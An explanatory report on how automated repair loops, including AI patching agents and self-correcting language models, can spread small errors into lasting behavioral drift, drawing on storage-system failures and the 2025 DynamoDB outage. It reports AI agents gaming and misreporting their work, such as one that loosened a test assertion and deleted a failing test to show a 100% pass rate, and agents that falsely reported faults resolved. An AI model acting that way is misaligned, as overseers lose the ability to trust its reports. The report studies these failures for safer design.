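# Error Correction and Automated Repair as a Source of Behavioral Drift

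## What a repair loop is and how its errors could change behavior

Automated repair is the use of software to find and correct faults in other software, in stored data or in AI models, without a person making each correction. For example, a cloud service restarts a crashed server, a coding agent writes a patch for a bug report, and a language model rereads and revises its own answer. Most of these processes run many times on the same system, and each run starts from the result of the last one. Repair is meant to restore correct function, but it could also carry a small error forward, or enlarge it, until the system does something its owners never chose and nobody has noticed.

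In an invented example, an online shop's written policy is to refund exactly what the customer paid. A customer returns two identical items bought as a bundle for $20.01. The refund service calculates each item's refund separately, rounds $10.005 up to $10.01, and pays $20.02, one cent too much. A repair agent finds the cause and changes the code to always round down. The patch passes the shop's tests, which check that no refund exceeds the payment, and goes live. A customer who returns the same bundle now gets $20.00. The code's rule has changed from refunding what the customer paid to refunding at most that, without anyone deciding to change it.

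A month later the accounting system flags a mismatch, because the expected amount in its ledger is still $20.01. The agent reads the refund code, sees that it always rounds down, takes this as the shop's policy and changes the ledger to match. It also adds a test that checks for $20.00. Both systems and the test now use the wrong amount, and the test will fail if an engineer restores the written policy.

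### The parts of a repair loop

A repair loop is a process that repeatedly detects a fault, proposes a change, checks it and installs it. It has seven parts: detection, diagnosis, a reference, a proposal, validation, installation and a record. A corruption is a small error in the system, the reference or the repair mechanism itself, and the damage it does depends on which part it affects.

A repair loop attempts a repair only when it detects a fault. A poor detector misses faults, which then remain, or raises false alarms, which cause the loop to change things that work. A repair that turns something correct into something wrong is a miscorrection. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) separately measures a repair rate, the chance that a round of fixing makes incorrect code correct, and a damage rate, the chance that it breaks correct code.

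During diagnosis, the loop looks for the cause of a symptom. In *Agentic Self-Healing for Data and AI Pipelines*, Eshun, Murage and colleagues (2026) point out that a symptom usually appears several steps downstream of its cause, and that a language model will produce a fluent explanation even when the evidence doesn't support it. If the diagnosis is wrong, the loop changes a healthy component and leaves the real fault in place, where it may soon trigger another repair.

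The reference is whatever the loop treats as correct: a specification, a test suite, a healthy copy, an earlier version or a model's own judgment. A corrupted reference probably has the widest effect, because every other part can work perfectly and still move the system toward the wrong target. The error in the second refund repair was in the reference. In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) expected self-managing systems to reduce human error overall but to "greatly magnify the consequences" of any mistake people make when specifying goals. They also expected such mistakes to be very hard to trace.

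The proposal is the candidate change, which may fix the fault but also alter something else. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) describes AI-written security patches that subtly changed how an application behaved.

The validator is the check that a proposed repair must pass before the loop installs it. Some validators barely test the repair. *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents* (2026) discusses a passing test that would also have passed on the original, buggy code. A validator can also become weaker if the loop can edit it. Lee (2026), in *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair*, documents an agent that could not get a test to pass and replaced the requirement that a value equal 5 with one that almost any value satisfies.

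Installation puts the change into the running system. An error at this stage can leave the system running a version that the validator never checked, or send a bad change to every machine at once. Eshun and colleagues add that a wrong fix can set off new alerts, which lead to more fixes, so their design caps the number of automated actions per day and gives priority to changes that engineers can reverse.

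The record stores what happened in each repair for use in later ones. Systems sometimes recover by coincidence, and if the record attributes the recovery to the last fix tried, the system will suggest that fix again. For this reason, Eshun and colleagues label each stored episode by whether a person or only the software confirmed the recovery. Their design also turns recurring fixes into set rules, so a wrongly credited fix could in principle become permanent. But using records can also speed up recovery. In the self-healing web system of *When Web Apps Heal Themselves* (2026), average recovery time fell by 18.6% after five iterations as the system drew on its logs of earlier repairs.

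The classic form of the loop comes from autonomic computing, a program IBM launched in 2001 to build computer systems that manage themselves. Kephart and Chess, both at IBM, described a manager that monitors a system, analyzes what it observes, plans a change and executes it, using shared knowledge at each step. Engineers call this MAPE-K. Monitoring corresponds to detection, analysis to diagnosis, planning to the proposal and execution to installation. The shared knowledge contains both the reference and the record, so the results of past repairs can easily become part of the standard for future ones.

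That diagram has no separate box for validation. Kephart and Chess place it after installation, when the system has applied a patch and retests. In their example, an upgraded accounting program prints $102.98 where the old version printed $1,102.98. The tests find the faulty output within minutes and the system reverts. Comparison with an earlier version works well for an error of a thousand dollars, but it would catch the missing cent only if the tests included an order like the $20.01 bundle. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) presents a recent variant that adds a validation phase between planning and execution and assigns it to fixed, rule-based software separate from the planner. It argues that nobody can guarantee anything about a planner that may also carry out its own plans.

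### Kinds of loop and what each treats as correct

Many current repair loops fix language models or use them to make the repairs. A language model is a neural network that predicts each piece of text from the text before it. Its behavior depends on its parameters, which are numbers (often billions of them) set during training, and on its context, the text it receives at the time. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Because it changes the parameters, it can alter behavior on inputs that look nothing like those examples. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a language model together with software that runs it in a cycle of planning, acting through tools and observing the outcome. Because context also affects behavior, the notes an agent stores and reads back can permanently change how it behaves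 without any training. *Agent Drift* (2026) locates the drift it describes in this shared memory and context.

| Kind of loop | What it changes | Usual reference |
|---|---|---|
| Self-healing infrastructure | Servers, stored data, configurations | A declared target state, a healthy copy or the last working version |
| Patching agent | Program code | A test suite and the bug report |
| Self-critique | The model's current answer | The model's own judgment |
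| Self-distillation | The model's parameters | Outputs or probabilities from the model itself or a copy of it |
| Agent that rewrites its memory | Stored notes, instructions, tools | Feedback on past tasks |
| Corrective retraining | The model's parameters | Corrected examples and test scores |

These loops differ most in how independent the reference is of the repair. A healthy copy on another disk does not change when software repairs the first disk. A test suite is less secure because, even if people wrote it, it usually sits beside the program it tests, where a patching agent can often edit it. Such agents are now ordinary products. *Introducing Agentic Autofix for code and dependencies* (Jiang, 2026) announced Microsoft's version for Azure DevOps in October.

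*Autohealing Moneybot* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at the payments company Block that repairs the financial assistant in its Cash App. Separate agents reproduce a reported failure, diagnose it, write a fix, verify it and open a request for review. Engineers control the reference by defining good behavior, and they decide what ships. The assistant runs on language models, which can answer the same question differently each time, so one passing run is weak evidence that a fix worked. The loop therefore runs a failing conversation ten times before any fix, or twenty if the failure appears only once, and then compares failure rates before and after. It has helped produce more than 40 verified fixes.

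In self-critique, a model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it. Without outside input, the only check on the answer is the same model that made the mistake. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) describes such a loop as "an agent agreeing with itself." Of fifty published coding loops that Macedo classified, 70% relied mainly on a deterministic test or a fixed rule instead, and 22% on a model acting as judge.

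Self-distillation trains a model on outputs or probabilities that it, or a copy of it, produced. Developers can use it to preserve old abilities while training new ones. The training treats everything the earlier model produced as correct, including its mistakes.

Agents that rewrite their memory use a history of what seemed to work as their reference. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as self-evolving only if its updates persist and change how it acts. Because the updates persist, so do the errors in them. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a case much like the refund example, in which a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good feedback begins to offer refunds nobody asked for.

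Corrective retraining uses new examples to train a fault out of a model, and the choice of training signal matters. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) identifies drift in the training data as a key failure when the only signal is unit tests, which are small automatic checks of single functions. It reduces this drift by mixing in reference data from outside the loop.

### Decay, accumulation and amplification

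Behavioral drift is a lasting change in a system's behavior, over repair cycles, away from what its owners intended. A bad patch that the next cycle reverts is not drift, and neither is a deliberate policy change. The intended behavior must be defined outside the loop, because a loop that has adopted the wrong rule will not flag behavior that follows that rule as an error.

An error can take three courses under repeated repair. In decay, an initial corruption gets smaller from cycle to cycle. In accumulation, each cycle adds new errors, so the total grows although no single error does. Amplification means that the repair itself enlarges or spreads the initial corruption. Suppose a refund service starts out underpaying by 8 cents per hundred refunds:

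| Pattern | Start | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 | Cycle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decay (each cycle halves the error) | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Accumulation (each cycle adds a new error of 2) | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Amplification (each cycle enlarges the error by half) | 8 | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40.5 |

After one cycle the lower two rows, at 10 and 12, would be hard to tell apart in practice, but they call for different remedies. Engineers can separate them with a control run on a system with no planted fault, which a loop that accumulates errors will damage and a loop that only amplifies them will leave alone. The invented shop shows amplification by spreading, since one rounding rule moved from the refund code into the ledger and then into the tests. It would have shown accumulation if each patch had introduced an unrelated small mistake. Real loops can do both at once, and whether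 the total then shrinks or grows depends on the rates, in a way that the mathematics of repeated correction makes precise.

### Why drift can go unnoticed

A repair loop reports success when its own validator passes. If the validator shares the corruption, or doesn't check the behavior that changed, the loop mistakenly reports success. The agent in Lee's case study deleted a test that kept failing, and its report then showed a 100% pass rate. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process restored a database fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved, each time after a check that had succeeded in the brief gap before the fault returned. Separate checks on the outcome, which the agent did not control, caught all 11 false reports.

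Checks that an agent writes for itself may also leave out what matters. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs along with checks meant to detect when the programs stopped working, and then changed the environment. In four of five task domains, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures, although the stronger agents usually repaired the program once someone called them. The improvement process had kept whichever version scored best at the task and did not reward reliable checks. The changed environment, not a faulty repair, caused these failures, so they are evidence only about detection. The problem also looks partly fixable, since OpenAI's Codex went from missing 69% of failures in one game to missing 6% when told that only its checks would call it back. Three weaker open models still missed most of theirs.

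Cruz argues in *VIGIL* that monitors that examine one session at a time cannot detect drift that emerges only across sessions. Human review can also weaken over time. Eshun and colleagues warn that when an agent is usually right, reviewers begin to approve its work without scrutinizing it.

Under drift, the refund service still answers every request on time and in the right format, but the amount is slightly wrong. In an outage, by contrast, requests fail, alarms go off and customers complain, so somebody starts looking for the cause.

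Unlike deliberate tampering, drift needs no attacker. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) contrasts a discrete attack with gradual drift that shows no detectable anomaly at any single step. The distinction is not always sharp. An Anthropic Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks while customers talked it into zero prices and free stock, until the business went broke, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies this case as drift. An attacker could also plant the first corruption and let the repair loop spread it; Kephart and Chess already worried about attackers who alter a self-managing system's high-level policies. Access controls defend against such an attacker, but not against a rounding rule that an authorized agent installed after every test had passed.

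## When repeated correction reduces error and when it adds to it

The simplest model of a repair loop needs only its repair rate r and its damage rate b, the chances that one cycle fixes a wrong item or breaks a correct one. An item might be a record, a test case or an answer. If a is the share of items that are correct now, the share after one more cycle is

a′ = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)r

The first term counts the correct items that survive, and the second counts the wrong items that the loop fixes. Accuracy stops changing when the loop breaks as many items as it fixes, at a = r/(r + b).

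If r = 0.3 and b = 0.05, the loop is six times as likely to fix a wrong item as to break a correct one, and accuracy settles at 0.3/0.35, or about 0.857. A system with 600 correct items out of 1,000 improves to 690 after one cycle and about 749 after two. A system that starts with 920 correct items gets worse, because the first cycle fixes 24 of its 80 wrong items but breaks 46 correct ones. That leaves 898 correct, which falls to about 884 after the second cycle and eventually to about 857. At that level, each cycle still breaks about 43 items and fixes about 43 others, so accuracy stays steady while the set of wrong items keeps changing.

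Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, uses the same accounting to derive a break-even rule. A correction cycle helps only if r, the share of wrong items it fixes, is greater than b, the share of correct items it breaks, multiplied by a/(1 − a), where a is the system's accuracy before the cycle. That multiplier is 3 for a system that is 75% correct and 19 for one that is 95% correct. At 95%, a cycle that breaks more than about 5.3% of correct items does net harm even if it fixes every wrong one. A cycle that helps a less accurate system can therefore harm a more accurate one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions* (2026) points out that this matters most for reasoning models that already answer most questions correctly.

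The starting accuracy does not affect where the loop settles. Each cycle multiplies the distance from that resting point by 1 − r − b, here 0.65. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives this for language models that revise their own answers, and reports that rates measured in one round were good predictors of accuracy over five.

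The repair rate r and the breakage rate b both depend on the detector, the repair step and the validator. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of correct items, half of the resulting changes break the item, and the validator passes half of the broken versions. Then b = 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. A validator that passes only a tenth of the broken versions lowers b to 0.01 and raises the accuracy at which the loop settles from 0.857 to 0.968. Doubling r to 0.6 while b stays at 0.05 would raise it only to 0.923. If b is zero, accuracy approaches 100% for any r above zero.

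### A fixed or a moving reference

The two-rate model assumes that "correct" keeps the same meaning throughout. The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel experiment, which he credited to Lloyd Nelson, to show what happens when people adjust a process after every result. Someone drops a marble through a funnel onto a target marked on paper, and the marble comes to rest a little way off at random. *Deming's Quality Experiments Revisited* (Olsen, 2007) sets out Deming's four rules for moving the funnel between drops. In the table, s is the typical size of the random scatter along one direction, and variance is the average squared distance from the target.

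| Rule | Adjustment after each drop | Variance of the nth result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave the funnel over the target | s² |
| 2 | Move the funnel from its current position to offset the last error | 2s² |
| 3 | Start again from the target and offset the last error | ns² |
| 4 | Place the funnel over the spot where the marble landed | ns² |

Under Rule 2, the funnel sits off target by the scatter of the previous drop, in the opposite direction. The next result contains two independent scatters, so the variance doubles. Under Rule 4, each result equals the previous result plus a new scatter, so the results form a random walk, and the result after n drops is the sum of n scatters. If the scatter is 1 cm, the hundredth marble typically lands about 1 cm from the target under Rule 1, 1.4 cm under Rule 2 and 10 cm under Rule 4. Rule 3 produces the same variance as Rule 4, but successive results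 swing from one side of the target to the other.

Rule 2 keeps the target as its reference, which limits the error. Rule 4 replaces the reference with the latest output, so nothing pulls the system back to the target. Georgantzas and Orsini's *Tampering Dynamics* gives the example of a construction firm that draws each new set of blueprints from the last set, until the drawings no longer match the building. The repair agent in the invented shop followed Rule 4 when it changed the ledger to match the refund code.

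A patching agent that rewrites code because an unreliable test failed once is closer to Rule 2. Pyzdek warns in *Tampering effects and diagnosis* that Rule 2 can go unnoticed indefinitely because its output is stable. The repeated test runs in Block's loop help prevent this kind of overreaction.

In Shraim's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation* (2018), students launched balls from a small catapult. The calculated range for normal launches was 11.1 inches wide when they left the settings alone and 28.1 inches wide when they could adjust the catapult to hit a target. This increase is larger than Rule 2 alone would produce, perhaps because the students could change several settings at once. It was a classroom demonstration with one small team, so it illustrates the effect but doesn't measure it precisely.

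Leaving a process alone is the best rule only if the process is stable. *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment* (Macgregor, 1990) objected that stable processes are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where active control had worked very well for decades. The arithmetic supports this objection. If the whole apparatus also shifts at random by a tenth of s between drops, the shifts add up without adjustment, and after about 100 drops the variance exceeds that of Rule 2, which stays near 2s². Correcting only a fifth of each deviation keeps the variance at about 1.14s². On a perfectly stable process, the same correction raises the variance only from s² to 1.11s².

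### Behavior the validator does not check

In the funnel experiment somebody measures every result, but a validator measures only part of what a program or model does.

Suppose each repair halves the error in the behavior that the tests cover. It also slightly changes the refund on a type of order that no test covers. This change has a consistent part, the proposer's bias m, and a random part of typical size s. After ten repairs the checked error is about a thousandth of its original size. The unchecked refund has moved by about nm, give or take s√n, because random changes partly cancel and a bias always adds in the same direction. With a bias of 0.1 cents and a random part of 1 cent, the two contributions are:

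| Repairs | Shift from bias (cents) | Typical shift from random errors (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 32 |

The bias starts at a tenth of the random error and equals it after (s/m)², or 100, repairs. A reviewer who looked at any single repair would see a change of about a cent in either direction and have no reason to suspect a pattern. Using one model for every repair probably makes this worse, because its biases are the same each time, while those of a group of engineers differ and partly cancel.

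A one-sided validator can also cause drift in one direction when the proposer's changes are random. The invented shop's tests reject only refunds that are too high, so random changes can push refunds below the correct amount but not above it, and customers lose money on average.

Repair also changes which errors remain. Suppose a system has 100 errors, of which the validator can detect 60. If the loop removes half of the detectable errors in each cycle, about 4 of them are left after four cycles, along with all 40 that the validator can't detect. The validator could detect 60% of the errors at the start and can now detect about 9% of those that remain, although it has not changed.

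Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, measured a correction loop whose checker missed many errors. A small language model answered grade-school math problems, and a second model checked the answers without seeing the correct ones. When the checker rejected an answer, a teacher model supplied a replacement, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on these replacements. The checker's estimate of the error rate in the delivered answers stayed near 3% in every round, but the true rate, measured against the answer key, rose from 14% to as high as 32%. The true error rate of a copy of the small model that was not fine-tuned stayed near 13%, so the fine-tuning caused most of the increase.

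Errors accumulated here, and the checker detected none of the increase. The researchers trained only once, so another run might follow a different path, but the gap between 3% and 32% is too large to be explained by variation between runs. Fine-tuning on the rejected problems damaged the small model's general performance, which is a cruder cause than a slow bias. Rajput and colleagues had expected the model to improve until only errors the checker couldn't detect remained, leaving an error rate of roughly the initial rate times the share of errors the checker misses. None of their real loops improved the model, so only theory and simulation support that prediction. With the same checker, the share of errors missed rose from 12% for the smallest model tested to 55% for one with 14 billion parameters, apparently because more capable models make subtler mistakes.

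### Unreliable correctors

Some systems keep several copies of a result and restore it by majority vote, which works well if the component that counts the votes is reliable. John von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952) analyzes the case where that component can also fail.

Let each of three copies be wrong with probability p, independently of the others. At least two of them are wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. The voter itself malfunctions with probability e and then outputs the opposite of the majority. The result is wrong if the majority is wrong and the voter works, or if the majority is right and the voter fails. Together these give

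p′ = e + (1 − 2e)(3p² − 2p³)

In a repeated vote, three results of this kind become the inputs of the next round. Starting from copies that are wrong 20% of the time, the error rate develops as follows:

| Voter error (e) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 11.2% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| 8% | 20% | 16.7% | 14.3% | 12.6% | 10.7% |
| 20% | 20% | 26.2% | 30.2% | 33.1% | 50% |

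Repeated voting can reduce error only if voters fail less than 1/6 of the time (e < 1/6). At or above that rate, voting worsens every starting error rate below one half, and the output ends up no better than a coin toss. Below 1/6, voting helps only copies whose error rate is above the level that repeated voting settles at. As in the two-rate model, a mediocre corrector can therefore make a good system worse. For example, when voters fail 8% of the time, copies that are wrong 5% of the time produce a result that is wrong 8.6% of the time.

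Under von Neumann's formula, voting can also amplify error. If the copies start out wrong more than half the time, voting drives them further toward the wrong value, because majority voting selects the value most copies hold, whether or not it is correct. With voters that err 1% of the time, a starting error of 60% rises to 64.5% after one round and 70.7% after two, and it approaches 99%.

Adding more copies to the vote helps to some extent. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends the limit to larger votes, and the formula gives about 23% for five copies and 27% for seven. The result can't be more reliable than the component that counts the final vote, no matter how many copies are used.

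The 1/6 limit applies only to restoring a value. A working machine must also use the same unreliable parts to compute between votes, and von Neumann's full construction needed e below 0.73%. He wrote that the 0.73% figure had no absolute significance, and later researchers raised it. *Tight Limits on Nonlocality from Nontrivial Communication Complexity* (2018) gives a limit of about 8.9% for formulas built from one common type of logic gate.

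All these results assume that errors are independent. If the three copies always fail together, a voter that errs 1% of the time raises the error rate from 20% to 20.6%. Three runs of one language model, or three models trained on similar data, probably fall between these extremes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

### The amplification factor

With a control run, engineers can also measure how much a loop shrinks or enlarges a particular error. They plant a corruption of known size in one of two identical copies of a system, run the loop on both for the same number of cycles and measure how far each ends up from the intended behavior. The amplification factor is

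A = (final deviation with the planted corruption − final deviation in the control run) / initial size of the corruption

A value below 1 means the corruption decayed, a value of 1 means it survived unchanged, and a value above 1 means the loop amplified it.

The subtraction works exactly for any loop in which the deviation d changes according to d′ = gd + c, where g is the share of the old deviation carried into the next cycle and c is the new error the loop adds. The control run contains all the effects of c, so subtracting it leaves gⁿ times the planted corruption after n cycles, and A = gⁿ. In the earlier table of refund errors, A after four cycles is about 0.06 for the decaying 8-cent error and about 5.1 for the amplified one. For the accumulating error, A is exactly 1, because a control run would have gained the same 8 cents.

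The factor does not measure accumulation, so engineers also need to report the control run's own deviation. Suppose the loop with r = 0.3 and b = 0.05 runs on a system with 920 correct items and on a copy in which a planted fault has reduced them to 820. After three cycles, the original system has about 874 correct items and the copy has about 847. The gap has shrunk from 100 to 27, for a factor of 0.27, so the planted fault is fading. But the loop has also reduced the number of correct items in the original system by 46.

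Rajput and colleagues use a different kind of comparison, an untrained model on which the loop never ran. Comparing against this model shows everything the loop did, but without a planted corruption it cannot show whether the loop enlarged any particular error.

The result also depends on what engineers measure. The rounding rule in the invented shop has a factor of 1 if they look only at the refund code, and 3 if they count the code, the ledger and the tests as one place each. A bounded scale limits how large the factor can be. For example, a corruption that makes 20% of items wrong can grow at most fivefold. When a loop behaves differently from run to run, that variation can hide a small planted error, so a single pair of runs is rarely enough.

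### What the models leave out

The two-rate model treats r and b as constants, but they often vary. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), code-repair agents had to keep revising, and in one setting the share of correct programs fell from 82.0% after the first revision to 67.3%, then rose to 69.3%. With fixed rates, the share would normally move steadily toward one level. Other settings in the same experiment showed little change, so the fall depended on the evidence the agents received and was not a general effect of repetition.

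Repair rates may also fall as the easy errors disappear. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer errors, but that those errors are harder to correct. If r fell from 0.3 to 0.1 while b stayed at 0.05, the resting point would drop from 0.857 to 0.667, and a forecast based on the first few cycles would be too optimistic. Reitich adds that the rates are specific to a particular operation, set of tasks and input, not to a model. In one of his tests, giving the revising model extra material from another model raised the number of working programs it broke from 28 to 100 out of 357.

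An average does not show how damage is distributed. A b of 0.05 could mean that each cycle breaks about 50 scattered items out of 1,000, or that one cycle in twenty breaks all of them. The formula gives the same expected accuracy after one cycle in both cases, but engineers would probably respond quickly to an outage and might not respond as quickly to scattered failures.

The funnel and bias models assume quantities that can change by small amounts. A refund can be a cent too low, but a permission check either blocks a user or doesn't, so a repair can't correct a fifth of the error. None of the four models includes an engineer who notices a problem and restores an old version, or a loop that stops once its checks pass. Stopping gives the loop fewer chances to break something, but leaves any error the checks don't detect.

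## Self-healing storage and cloud systems

Some of the clearest evidence that repair can spread an error comes from distributed storage systems. These systems keep copies of data on several machines, or nodes, so they can restore a damaged copy from an intact one. *Redundancy Does Not Imply Fault Tolerance* (Ganesan, Alagappan and colleagues, 2017) tested whether eight widely used systems recover this way.

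The researchers ran each system on three nodes, each holding a full copy of the data, and placed a software layer between the nodes and their disks. In each run, this layer caused one fault in one block on one node while a client read or updated an item. The layer either replaced the block with zeros or junk or reported that the disk could not read or write it. Two intact copies always remained, so a correct system should never have lost data or returned a wrong value.

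Most of the failures did not spread. The most common reaction, seen in all eight systems, was that the damaged node shut down. But in Redis, Cassandra and Kafka, the mechanisms that keep nodes consistent could turn a fault on one node into damage on all of them.

### How repair spread a single fault

In Redis, one node (the leader) accepts changes and the others (the followers) copy them. The leader stores every change in a log file. The version that Ganesan and colleagues tested did not protect user data in this file with checksums, which are short numbers computed from data and recomputed later to detect changes. The leader therefore loaded a corrupted value as if it were correct. When the followers resynchronized, they replaced their correct value with the corrupted one. All three copies then agreed, so comparing them could no longer reveal the error.

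Cassandra has no leader. When a client reads an item, one node compares several copies and, if they differ, installs a single value on all of them, a process called read repair. It keeps the value with the latest timestamp or, if the timestamps are equal, the value that sorts last. Disk damage to a value leaves its timestamp unchanged, so the sorting order decides. Suppose three nodes store a refund of 20.01, and a flipped bit changes one copy to 20.09. Read repair would then install 20.09 on all three nodes. If the flipped bit had produced 20.00 instead, read repair would have restored 20.01. A majority vote would choose 20.01 in both cases, because two of the three copies are intact.

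Kafka stores messages in a log and gives each one a checksum. If a node crashes while writing a message, the checksum won't match, and the node can safely delete the unfinished message because nobody has received confirmation of it. But when a disk damaged a message that Kafka had confirmed long before, the tested version also deleted that message, along with every later one. The damaged node could still become leader, and as leader it instructed the followers to delete the same messages. If the followers had already recorded those messages as safely stored, they crashed, and the system stopped accepting new messages. Otherwise they deleted the messages, which were then lost from every node without any error.

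In each system, similar damage in another place, or with another value, did no lasting harm:

| System | Repair spread the fault | The fault did no lasting harm |
|---|---|---|
| Redis | Corrupted value on the leader | Corrupted value on a follower |
| Cassandra | Corrupted value sorts after the correct one | Corrupted value sorts before the correct one |
| Kafka | Damaged message on the leader | Damaged message on a follower, which fetches the missing messages from the leader |

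The middle column shows amplification by spreading. Measured in corrupted copies, Cassandra's amplification factor after one repair cycle is 3 if the wrong value wins and 0 if it loses.

All three failures happened because the system let one node's data override the others' without good evidence that it was correct. Redis chose the leader's copy because it came from the leader, and Cassandra chose a value by sort order. Kafka detected the corruption but treated it as the result of a crash. Ganesan and colleagues found that many systems make this mistake, and they suspect developers rarely test recovery code thoroughly.

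These historical results apply to Redis 3.0.4, Cassandra 3.7 and Kafka 0.9, which are about ten years old. They show that such spread was possible, but not how often it happened. By the time of publication, developers of five of the eight systems had acknowledged the problems. Developers of ZooKeeper, which was also one of the eight, had fixed a bug that real users had encountered too. Redis relied on the underlying storage to keep data intact, and some file systems return an error instead of corrupted data.

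### Recovery that distinguishes a crash from corruption

Checksums would have exposed the corrupted values in Redis and Cassandra. Cassandra already supported them but checked them only when data compression was on. It then returned an error instead of spreading the corruption, but still didn't repair the bad copy. Kafka lost data despite having checksums, so it also needed a way to find out why a checksum had failed.

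Alagappan, Ganesan and colleagues (2018), in *Protocol-Aware Recovery for Consensus-Based Storage*, show how much can depend on that diagnosis. In the 2017 tests, ZooKeeper and a similar system, LogCabin, had avoided Kafka's failure by not letting a node that had deleted entries become leader. But that protection could fail if other nodes had problems at the same time. In one example with five nodes:

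1. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 hold three confirmed entries. Nodes 4 and 5 have fallen behind and hold none.
2. The disk damages the first entry on node 1, which deletes all three.
3. Nodes 2 and 3 crash. The remaining three nodes are a majority, so they elect node 1 as leader and accept new entries in place of the old ones.
4. Nodes 2 and 3 restart and replace their correct entries with the new leader's.

The last intact copies disappear in step 4, when two healthy nodes synchronize with a leader that has already lost the data. Alagappan and colleagues say administrators often wipe a faulty node by hand and let it rebuild itself from the others, which can cause the same loss.

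In the improved design, a node writes a small separate record along with each log entry. If an entry's checksum fails and this record is missing, a crash interrupted the write, and the node can discard the entry. If the record exists and other entries follow, the disk has damaged a finished entry. Only the last entry can be ambiguous, because the disk may have saved the record before it saved the whole entry. In that case, the node marks the entry as damaged and lets the group decide what to do with it.

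If the leader's own entry is damaged, the leader requests a copy from the other nodes. It restores the entry if any node has an intact copy, and discards it if a majority never had it, since the system can't have confirmed such an entry. Otherwise the leader waits, and if every copy of a confirmed entry is damaged, the system stays unavailable. Alagappan and colleagues tested this design in ZooKeeper and LogCabin. Both systems recovered safely from faults that made the original versions lose data or stop working, with little loss of speed.

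This remedy works only on data that changed after a program wrote it. In the invented shop, the repair agent wrote the wrong refund into the ledger, so the entry would have a valid checksum and every copy would match.

### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

Other repair loops keep services running, mostly by changing configurations such as the list of machines that should receive traffic. A fault in this kind of automation caused a major outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in October 2025. The outage began in DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

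Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of machines that can answer. Those machines change all the time, so AWS automated the updates. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a program called the Planner, which regularly writes a new plan of which machines to use, and three independent copies of another program, the Enactor, which install the plans. The outage in the Northern Virginia region developed as follows:

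1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and started installing it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly installed one of them.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's regional address and installed its old plan over the new one. It did not repeat the check, whose result was now out of date.
4. The second Enactor ran its usual clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just installed. This deleted the old plan that was now in use.
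5. DynamoDB's regional name no longer had any addresses, and the system was in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could install another plan.

The automation could not repair this, so engineers did it by hand. They identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and restored the addresses after just over two and a half hours. The validator had worked correctly in step 1, but the loop relied on its result long after the situation had changed. The outdated plan might have caused little trouble, but the clean-up then turned it into a complete loss of service. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault and add protections against incorrect plans.

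### Overload that outlasts its cause

New virtual machines still failed to start after DynamoDB came back at 2:25 AM. AWS can start a new virtual machine only on a physical server that has a lease, which is a registration that expires unless renewed. Many leases had expired during the outage. The system tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out before they finished, and it added new attempts to the queue. Engineers limited incoming work and restarted machines to clear the queues. The last leases were back at 5:28 AM, three hours after DynamoDB recovered.

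Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this kind of event in *Metastable failures in distributed systems*. In a metastable failure, a temporary trigger overloads a system, and the system's reaction keeps it overloaded after the trigger is gone. The reaction is often a retry, in which a program resends a request because it has received no answer.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in which a server can process 35 requests per time step and clients send 30. A client that gets no answer within four steps sends its request again. A short queue shrinks by 5 requests per step. But once about 140 requests are waiting, each new one waits about four steps (140/35), so its client starts to send it twice. The server then receives about 60 requests per step, and the queue keeps growing even after demand returns to normal.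 In the simulation, the backlog from a mild surge in demand cleared, while retries made the backlog from a more severe surge grow without limit.

Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 21 failures that appeared to follow this pattern, including four at AWS. Retries sustained more than half of them. The outages most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers recovered by directly reducing the load, for example by dropping requests. Public reports tend to cover only severe incidents, so shorter failures are probably underrepresented.

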